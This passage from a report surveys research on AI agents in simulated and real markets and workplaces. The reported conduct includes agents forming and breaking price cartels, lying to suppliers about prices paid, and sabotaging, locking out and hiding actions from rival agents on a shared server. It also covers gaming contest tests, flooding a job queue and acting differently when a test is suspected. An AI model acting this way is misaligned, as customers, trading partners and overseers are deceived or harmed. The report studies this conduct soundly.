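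Others have had less success with such instructions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a ban written into the prompt with an external enforcement mechanism. Lee reports that the mechanism reduced collusion and the ban did not. The firms in that study chose quantities instead of prices and ran different models, so its results don't contradict the more successful ones, but they suggest that a regulator shouldn't rely on a ban written into a prompt.

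### Markets that mix models

Lee tested what happens when firms use models from different vendors, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. A market of four firms contained four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four, which makes 11 compositions. Lee ran each composition 20 times and measured the last 50 of 200 periods. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

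| Models in the market | Δ | Average Δ of these models in single-model markets | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
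| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

In single-model markets, firms running Claude captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT none. The GPT firms captured none because they priced too high, not because they competed. Their prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, more than a cartel would have charged, and they lost sales. In four of the Gemini runs, all four firms also priced too high, opening at 3.00 and staying there. Each earned less than half the competitive profit, and the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

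Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Δ averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two-model markets with Gemini were more collusive than the average of the same models' single-model markets, while those with Claude but not Gemini were less collusive than that average. The market with all four models was also less collusive than the average of its models' single-model markets, despite including Gemini.

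Lee's explanation starts with the opening price, which was 3.00 for every Gemini firm and 2.50 for every Claude firm, in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped reacting to their rivals. Because Gemini started and stopped at higher prices, markets in which it ran two of the four firms tended to end up at a higher price. In the market with all four models, the single Gemini firm faced three rivals that opened lower on average, and they pulled its price down. DeepSeek undercut more persistently, which lowered prices in its markets with Claude. GPT never stopped adjusting its prices, and two GPT firms out of four were enough to keep most markets from settling.

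The identical opening prices illustrate a risk of sharing a model. Firms that buy the same model may start from the same price, and so partly coordinate their pricing without communicating. Cao and Hu (2026) study this case mathematically in *LLM Collusion*, where two sellers delegate pricing to the same pre-trained model and a parameter represents the model's internal bias.

The evidence on particular combinations is thin. Lee tested seven mixed markets, and none of the mixing effects was significant on the main test after correction for multiple tests. The market with all four models was less collusive on a second test, but the effect was barely significant. Some results also varied a lot between batches of runs. Markets with Gemini and GPT had an average Δ of 0.05 in the first 10 runs and 0.65 in the next 10, run a day later. The differences between single-model markets are better established,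 particularly the gap between Claude or Gemini and the other two models.

In markets that mixed two models, DeepSeek firms earned more than Claude firms, Claude firms more than Gemini firms, and all three more than GPT firms. The model that raised the price did not profit most. When Gemini and DeepSeek competed, for example, Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and had a Δ of 0.59, while DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 and had a Δ of 0.87. When Fish and colleagues gave rival firms different prompts, the agent with the profitability prompt also charged more and earned less.

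That gap persisted because firms rarely retaliated when undercut. After period 30, a Gemini firm that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude firm did so 18% of the time. Without punishment, these high prices don't count as collusion in the strict sense that Calvano and colleagues use. A more aggressive seller could also profit by undercutting them. If three firms hold the monopoly price and the fourth charges 1.50, it earns 0.34 per period instead of 0.20.

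### Why the studies seem to disagree

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, but Lee finds that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion to Lee's. Lee reports that they ran GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two-firm markets, with 90 runs under each set of rules, and that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

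The studies disagree partly because they use "heterogeneity" to mean different things. Keppo and colleagues mainly varied the sellers' goals and the information available to them, while keeping the model the same. Lee varied the model, as did Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. When Keppo and colleagues paired a large language model with a smaller one, the price hardly changed, which agrees with the other two studies.

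The studies also use different benchmarks. Lee compares a mixed market with the average of the single-model markets it combines. Keppo and colleagues compare an unequal pair with two patient sellers, the more collusive of the two possible equal pairs. By Lee's method, the benchmark for one patient and one short-sighted seller would be 1.64, the average of 1.80 and 1.47. The unequal pair charged 1.62, so the lower price came almost entirely from having one short-sighted seller rather than from the mismatch itself. With GPT-5-mini, the benchmark is 1.68 and the unequal pair charged 2.00, so the mismatch seems to have raised prices. The same comparison isn't possible for unequal data because Keppo and colleagues did not test two sellers who both lacked data on their rival.

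The kind of seller that joins the market matters. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) put language models in charge of firms that choose how much to produce and invest. The models produced less than firms in a competitive market would, and the price sometimes reached 200% of the competitive level. When a few of the largest firms instead followed a fixed rule, always choosing the most profitable response to recent conditions, the price returned to the competitive level. Language models still ran some of the remaining firms and adapted to the new competition.

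A regulator can't judge whether a market is safe just by checking whether its sellers use the same vendor or different ones. In Lee's markets, copies of one model produced anything from near-monopoly profits to none. A forecast would have to weight each result by how common that mix of models is among real sellers.

### A private channel

In most of these experiments, the agents could communicate only through their prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and were each told to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that a price war would burn everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Fish and colleagues point to a similar result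 from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which models could also send each other messages.

An explicit agreement on minimum prices is a cartel in the ordinary legal sense, so this result is easier to interpret than the others. Investigators can also look for the messages that record the agreement. Firms could reduce the risk by not giving pricing agents a way to contact rivals' agents, although a general-purpose assistant with an email account may already be able to do so.

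Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded without any direct channel, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Matching is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreement, because sellers with identical costs would also match each other in a competitive market. The evidence therefore depends on the price at which they matched. Anthropic presents the game as an example of conformity, meaning that copies of a model make the same choice in the same situation. Conformity can also hurt the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

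### Replacing a partner

Eschenbaum and colleagues ended collusion between Q-learning programs by swapping the programs' partners. The closest test with language models is in Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), but it involves checking work instead of setting prices.

Two agents repeatedly check code and then accept or reject each other's work. A rule says that an agent may accept only after seeing its partner's complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only messages of up to 200 characters, so neither can accept without breaking the rule. The reward is for correctly judging whether the partner's work was sound, which usually favours accepting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept anyway. Pairs that never received a reward did this in none of 10 episodes.

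For 15 pairs of agents on each of three models, Cahyono saved the pair's history after its second collusive episode and then restarted from it under different conditions. In one condition, the reward stopped and a fresh copy of the model replaced one agent. The new agent never accepted unverified work, so the pair stopped colluding, but the remaining agent kept accepting it in 73% of its decisions with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

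When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. The table shows how often a pair accepted each other's work at least twice in the five episodes after the replacement.

| Model | One experienced agent, one newcomer | Two newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 runs |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 runs |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 runs | 4 of 15 runs |

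Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. Once the reward had stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history. Cahyono concludes that a Q-learning program's collusion depends on its partner, whereas these language models had learned more generally to accept a summary as good enough evidence.

This result may not carry over to pricing. An agent's judgement of its partner's work is right or wrong whatever the partner decides, so the agent can benefit from a habit of accepting even when a newcomer rejects everything. But a seller that keeps its price high loses customers when a newcomer undercuts it. It is also debatable whether accepting a summary under a rule that nobody could satisfy amounts to collusion. Cahyono considers the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation and only their persistence a problem.

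Cahyono tried to run the test in two markets, one of them a duopoly with the prompts from Fish and colleagues. It failed because the fresh agents did not price competitively to begin with, so there was no way to tell whether high prices had survived the replacement or the newcomer had set them independently. Bringing in a newcomer that has never met its rival might therefore end high prices between two Q-learning programs but make little difference between two language models. Lee's markets of mixed models fit this view, because every run began with agents that had no shared history, and many still settled near the monopoly price.

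### Which models, and how much they reasoned

Many current models can write out long reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much they write. The studies used widely different models and settings.

| Study | Models | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, main experiment | GPT-4 | Short written explanation before each price |
| Fish and colleagues, 2026 check | GPT-5.2 | High |
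| Keppo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 versions with 32 and 14 billion parameters; GPT-5-mini | Reasoning models |
| Lee | Cheapest model from each of four providers | Off or minimal |
| Cahyono (checking work, not pricing) | GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | High |

Lee's single-model figures thus describe the cheapest models with reasoning switched off or nearly off. The GPT-5 nano firms' notes contained only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices, with no profit calculations. A more capable model, or the same one with more time to reason, might identify 2.62 as far too high.

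In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran a check with GPT-5.2 using the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. The average profit gives a Δ of about 0.43. If both firms had always charged 1.79, Δ would have been about 0.89, so prices must have differed considerably between firms or between runs. Prices were still well above the competitive level two years after the first experiment, but profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's had been with the same prompt. The researchers also changed how the agent stores its notes, so the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

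Stronger reasoning could raise or lower prices. It might keep firms from overshooting the monopoly price and help them understand why a price war would hurt them. Firms might also notice that rivals such as Lee's Gemini and Claude firms rarely retaliate, which makes undercutting attractive. None of the pricing results above comes from varying only the reasoning setting, with the model and prompt held fixed, so they don't show which effect is larger.

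Researchers chose cheap models partly because the experiments are expensive. Lee needed 176,000 replies, and each 1,000-period run by Keppo and colleagues took two to three days of computing. A shop that sets one price an hour needs 24 replies a day. At the prices and reply lengths Lee lists, those replies would cost between one and two cents a day from Claude Haiku, the most expensive of the four models. Such a shop could easily afford a flagship model, so Lee's figures may be of little use in predicting its prices. They are more relevant to a retailer with 100,000 products, which would pay more than $1,000 a day to price them all hourly with Haiku and has good reason to choose the cheapest model available.

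## Simulated businesses, workplaces and societies

An agent in the pricing game can only set a price. In more open-ended simulations, agents write emails, buy stock, share code and decide whom to hire, so researchers can find kinds of behaviour they did not plan to measure. This freedom makes the simulations look more like deployment, but it also makes their results harder to score, because few of them have an equivalent of Δ.

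### From a town to a workforce

The best-known early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a small simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed the invitation on as they met, and five of the 12 who received it turned up. The researchers wanted the characters to be believable stand-ins for people, and had human judges rate them on that.

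In August 2026 Anthropic reported on an experiment that was closer to a workforce, and it studied the agents as AI agents rather than as stand-ins for people. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried three prompts, in which it told the agents to form teams, told them which teams to form, or put one agent in charge as chief executive.

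Unlike in the pricing experiments, the prompts made little difference, and the games were consistently poor. The models differed mainly in how they handled shared code. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but the proposals often conflicted and few made it into the game. Agents running the later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because they avoided each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a lot of sharing with a high acceptance rate. A firm that tracked only the acceptance rate would have wrongly concluded that the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents worked well together.

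Anthropic also had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. With Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the cooperating agents used about four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), and roughly half their finds were in code outside the independent agents' assigned areas. In the code that both groups searched, they found a similar number of flaws per token. Most of the twelvefold gap therefore came from the larger token budget and wider search area, both of which Anthropic had set.

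### Vending machines side by side

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, has put more than 60 models through *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated year of running a vending machine in San Francisco. Each model starts with $500. It looks for suppliers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than 10 days in a row. Suppliers may try to cheat the model or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the model in the prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

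In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each agent separately.

A slide published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) lists Andon Labs' design principles: make the setting realistic, create incentives, and don't force the model into a particular behaviour. So nobody scripts the cartels that appear. But the incentive is unusually narrow, because only what the agent has banked by the last day counts, whereas a real owner also worries about lawsuits and next year's customers.

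The July 2026 round matched Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Each agent knew its rivals were AI models but saw them only under human names. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes one of their agreements. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol promptly cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the agents' "management" and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management answered every report with the same noncommittal message and never intervened.

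Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and this explains much of the temptation to cheat on a price agreement. Three sellers who split the customers equally at $2.15 each earn about $0.22 per customer in the market, after paying for the drink. A seller who charges $2.14 while the others hold their prices serves nearly everyone and earns $0.64, almost three times as much. In the standard duopoly, cutting from the monopoly price to 1.66 raised a firm's profit by only 22%. Agreements may therefore break more easily in the Arena than on a street where customers don't compare every machine.

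TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in this round, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. After abandoning one agreement, Opus 5 left Kimi K3 unaware of it for a week. Shoppers can gain very little from a broken agreement. Sol's betrayal saved them one cent. After Opus 5 responded, both machines were charging $2.14, still 43% above cost. Recording what customers paid over the year is therefore more informative than counting cartels or how many of them fail.

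### Collusion from one model to the next

Andon Labs' reports over five months describe very different behaviour.

| Report, 2026 | Models in the Arena | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| May | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel in five games; Opus 4.8 accepted invitations; GPT-5.5 never did |
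| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

These were explicit agreements, made by email. In one case, Opus 4.8 accepted a proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened other sellers with a price war if they broke the agreed price, a kind of punishment that researchers struggled to find among language models in the pricing game.

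Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also compares the models in the company's other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. This suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to collude, but if the two models were equally prone, a gap at least this wide would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel. Email volume doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because the share of Fable 5's emails that dealt with coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

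The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is much harder to attribute to chance. If six cartels had been distributed at random among ten games, all six would have fallen in Opus 5's games only once in 210 times. But Andon Labs changed the rivals as well as the model. Opus 5 faced a seller that proposed price floors, while Opus 5.5 faced two that did not collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) does report that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time, so it didn't avoid colluding merely because the idea never occurred to it. Testing both versions against the same opponents would give a cleaner comparison.

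Four games are also too few to establish that Opus 5.5 rarely colludes. A model that formed a cartel in half its games would form none in four games about 6% of the time. Samples are this small partly because runs are expensive, with a solo year with Opus 5.5 costing $476 in fees. Runs also vary widely. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the paper that introduced the original version, found that every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

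Successive versions of a model differ in their training, and Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave when their training environments reward it. If that is right, developers have some control over the cartel rate from one release to the next, and a forecast about "Claude" or "language models" can go out of date within weeks. The May results would have been a poor guide to July's, and the July results an even worse guide to September's. A firm that has tested its own agent needs to test it again whenever the vendor replaces the model.

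Progress on collusion also doesn't guarantee progress elsewhere. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. GPT-6 Sol also stayed out of cartels, but by that standard it was the first GPT model the company had caught lying to suppliers.

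Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. TechFeed notes that, five days before Andon Labs published its findings, Anthropic reported in its launch material that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. A standard audit and a year-long contest for money give a model different incentives to deceive, so an average from one may be a poor guide to behaviour in the other. Forecasts of a purchasing agent's behaviour should give more weight to the contest, since the agent will probably have similar incentives.

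Press reports are another source of error. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) credits Opus 5 with a record $11,182 from a year of competition. In Andon Labs' own results, that figure is the average for solo runs, with no rival machines, so it can't show that cheating its competitors was profitable.

### Copies of one model

In its August experiments, Anthropic also studied groups of agents running on the same model. In an early version of the game-building exercise, 30 agents started at the same time, and each had to name its own line of work on the shared code. Eighteen chose the name "mvp-game-loop". In a simulated writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of the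 same two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Copies of a model may do harm by making the same mistakes. Suppose a bank has 12 copies vote on each loan application, and each copy is wrong on 10% of them. If the errors were independent, at least seven copies, a majority, would be wrong on about one application in 20,000. If the copies always made the same errors, the majority would be wrong on one in ten. Each copy has the same error rate in both cases, so testing one copy wouldn't tell the bank whether the copies shared their errors.

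Anthropic's examples don't show where real copies fall between those extremes, partly because a name or a story title has no wrong answer. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to be much more alike than people would be in the same situation. The bank's copies would have nearly the same instructions and would read the same application, so the finding is more likely to apply to them than to shopping agents from thousands of households. The 30 agents also started at the same moment. If they had arrived one by one, the later ones could have seen that the name was taken.

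Similar choices cause problems when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

The numbers in that run depend heavily on the lack of a rate limit, which Anthropic left out. An operator can limit how often each user may ask, and a limit of one request a minute would have made this flood impossible. The incentive behind the flood does carry over to deployed agents. An agent that asks more often than its rivals gets more jobs done, and copies of one model are likely to notice this at the same time. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents'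 instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate.

### Facts that one agent holds

A group of agents may also decide badly because its members don't pool what they know. Psychologists study this in people with "hidden profile" tasks, and Anthropic gave the same kind of task to groups of four agents. Each group discussed two options in a decision such as hiring, investing or buying property, and then voted. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that no other agent had, and these were enough to make the other option the right one.

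In groups running Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of 400 trials. For the other models, the figure was between 17% and 36%, although a single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents each voted by tossing a coin, a majority would choose the right option 31% of the time, so for most of these models the discussion helped little or did harm.

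Anthropic built every case so that the shared facts misled the group, so these percentages are not error rates for real committees of agents. If one hiring decision in 20 had that structure and the agents got three-quarters of those wrong, they would get about four decisions in 100 wrong for this reason. Nobody knows how many real decisions have that structure, and the share will vary with how a firm distributes its information. A firm can also avoid much of the problem by giving one agent the whole file, which a human committee often can't do. The experiment is most relevant where something prevents any one agent from seeing all the facts, such as privacy rules or agents belonging to different companies.

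Agents can also be too trusting. In a related test, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only the reports of four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the reports overlapped enough for contradictions to appear. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making agents more sceptical would help here but hurt in the group decisions, where the others need to believe the one agent with an inconvenient fact. A vendor that tuned its agents to pass one of these tests might therefore make them worse at the other.

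### Three agents with incompatible tasks

One Anthropic experiment simulated an administrative mistake that a real firm could make. Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They interfered with one another's programs, cut off access and disguised what they were doing. In some episodes, one agent locked the others out for good or the others gave up. In others, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted, apologised in written notes, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

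With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, meaning all three agents agreed to a resolution. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The truce rate doesn't measure how the agents behaved beforehand, and Mythos-class models often locked their rivals out before making peace. On a live server, the damage done before a truce could matter more than how the conflict ended.

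Even some episodes that ended peacefully would trouble the people who had assigned the work. In several, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up their own users' instructions. The agent using Rust had worked out which tests would look neutral but probably favour Rust. One can see this as sensible bargaining, or as three agents making a decision that belonged to their employer.

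Although its set-up is contrived, this experiment is more than a proof of concept because Anthropic modelled it on behaviour it had already seen in real use. But 120 episodes of one scenario cannot show how often firms issue incompatible instructions. The agents also had enough control over the shared server to lock each other out, which a careful administrator might not allow.

Each conflict also involved three copies of one model, so Mythos 5's truces may depend on meeting opponents that are equally ready to make peace. A version of the transfer test that Eschenbaum and colleagues used on pricing programs would help check this, by replacing one of the three copies with an Opus 4.6 agent and counting the truces again. Firms that buy from several vendors, or update their agents at different times, will have mixed groups like this.

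### Agents that suspect a test

Applying any of these results to deployed AI assumes that the agents would behave similarly if the consequences were real. Recent models often consider the possibility that the consequences are not real. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may consider this possibility without believing it, but even a suspicion could affect what it does.

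Models that suspect they are in a simulation can behave worse than they would in deployment. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 coordinated prices with other sellers by message after noting that the simulation allowed it. When Anthropic re-created some security incidents in a simulated setting, its models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from that result because the models had correctly identified the simulation.

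A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also make its behaviour look better. On another occasion, Opus 4.8 declined to collude because doing so was risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks the model was worried about punishments that someone might have programmed into the simulation. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on ethical grounds. A table of results would count both refusals the same, but only Sonnet 4.5's gives much reason to expect good behaviour when nobody is checking.

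Awareness of being in a simulation also doesn't push a model consistently one way within a single run. Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It refused throughout to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever would be easy to detect, which would make its behaviour depend on how closely it thinks someone is watching.

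According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled reading in the benchmark's paper that every product had a set price sensitivity and base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Its guesses were partly correct, since Andon Labs does program suppliers to cheat and fail. If suspicion caused the timid trading, the low score understates how well the model would run a real vending machine.

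Some simple arithmetic shows how little a test can reveal when nearly every run involves suspicion. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, a the rate of collusion in those runs, and b the rate in the others. Then

observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose that a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and colludes in 10% of all runs. If it never colludes when unsuspecting, it colludes in 10.4% of the runs in which it suspects a test. If it always colludes when unsuspecting, that figure is 6.3%. The overall rate is therefore compatible with any rate of collusion when the model is unsuspecting, which is the rate a forecaster needs if agents in real jobs take their surroundings at face value. But an agent may also suspect a test when it is dealing with real customers. It will then behave much as it did in the simulation, and the rate from runs in which it suspected a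 test is the better guide.

Researchers could look separately at the 4% of runs without any sign of suspicion, but they would need about 2,500 runs to collect 100 of them. Those runs might also differ from the rest in other ways. For example, an obvious chance to cheat makes a scenario both more tempting and more likely to raise suspicion, so comparing runs with and without signs of suspicion wouldn't isolate the effect of suspicion. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down.

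A more direct approach is to reduce the model's suspicion that it is being tested. One of Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, describes dampening the internal patterns of activity that represent being evaluated, then auditing the altered model. If misconduct rises, the ordinary test was probably too reassuring. However, the dampening may also change other things about the model, and customers won't use the altered version.

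TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs has a broader doubt. People can behave ruthlessly in a video game and decently outside it, but nobody has established that AI models separate the two as reliably. If a model cheats because it believes its customers are imaginary, it is safe only as long as it can tell when customers are real. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk by Petersson, this uncertainty is one reason Andon Labs also gives agents real shops to run.

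## Simulations set beside a real counterpart

The best evidence on how far to trust a simulation comes from paired trials, in which researchers compare the outcomes of the same case in simulation and in reality. Such trials are rare. More often, someone builds a real version of a setting that others have simulated, but changes several things. These looser comparisons can still reveal what a simulation left out.

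### Real shops run by agents

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, was meant to show how results from Vending-Bench carry over to the physical world. Anthropic describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers on Slack. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so part of the business was simulated, but the customers and their money were real.

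Claudius found suppliers and reordered stock on time, but it lost money. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. An employee questioned why the shop had a staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius then announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

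Models had already behaved erratically over long runs in Vending-Bench, which gave some warning of how Claudius would behave. Claudius invented a conversation with a supplier's employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. But the simulation gave no warning that Claudius would be talked into discounts, because the simulated customers cannot argue for a lower price.

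In later simulations, by contrast, newer Claude models fixed prices and lied to suppliers. This difference is weak evidence that simulations exaggerate how ruthless agents are, because Claudius, which ran the office shop in Project Vend, used older models, and Andon Labs told the simulated agents that only their final bank balance counted. The shop also had no rival AI seller to form a cartel with, so Project Vend provides no evidence about collusion.

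Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks at a loss largely disappeared in the second phase, after the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, showed it what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, and employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. A new shop with curious customers might do worse.

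Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the manager may have been a hindrance, partly because it shared Claudius's blind spots. Copies of one model had the same problem in simulated workplaces, but here it cost real money. A third agent, which sold custom merchandise, was more useful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

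Claudius and Cash were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. A simulation would reveal this problem only if its designers had included that law.

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent in these businesses directs other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics, while people do the physical work. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that one agent, Luna, received $100,000 and a three-year lease. Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. At a café in Stockholm, another agent bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which the agent suggested using a high-speed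 oven until staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

Vending-Bench could not have revealed this mistake, because nothing in a simulated vending machine needs cooking. But people at the café noticed it, and a simulation without staff may make agents look more dangerous than they would be under supervision. These accounts overrepresent amusing errors, so they are a poor guide to how often agents order badly.

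### A market for real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to a paired trial with several AI agents. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then bargained for each of them with a budget of $100. Nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

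Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and belongings, but only one run was real. In the real run and one simulated run, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

On average, Opus agents received $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, in markets where the median price was $12. But participants rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically for the two models.

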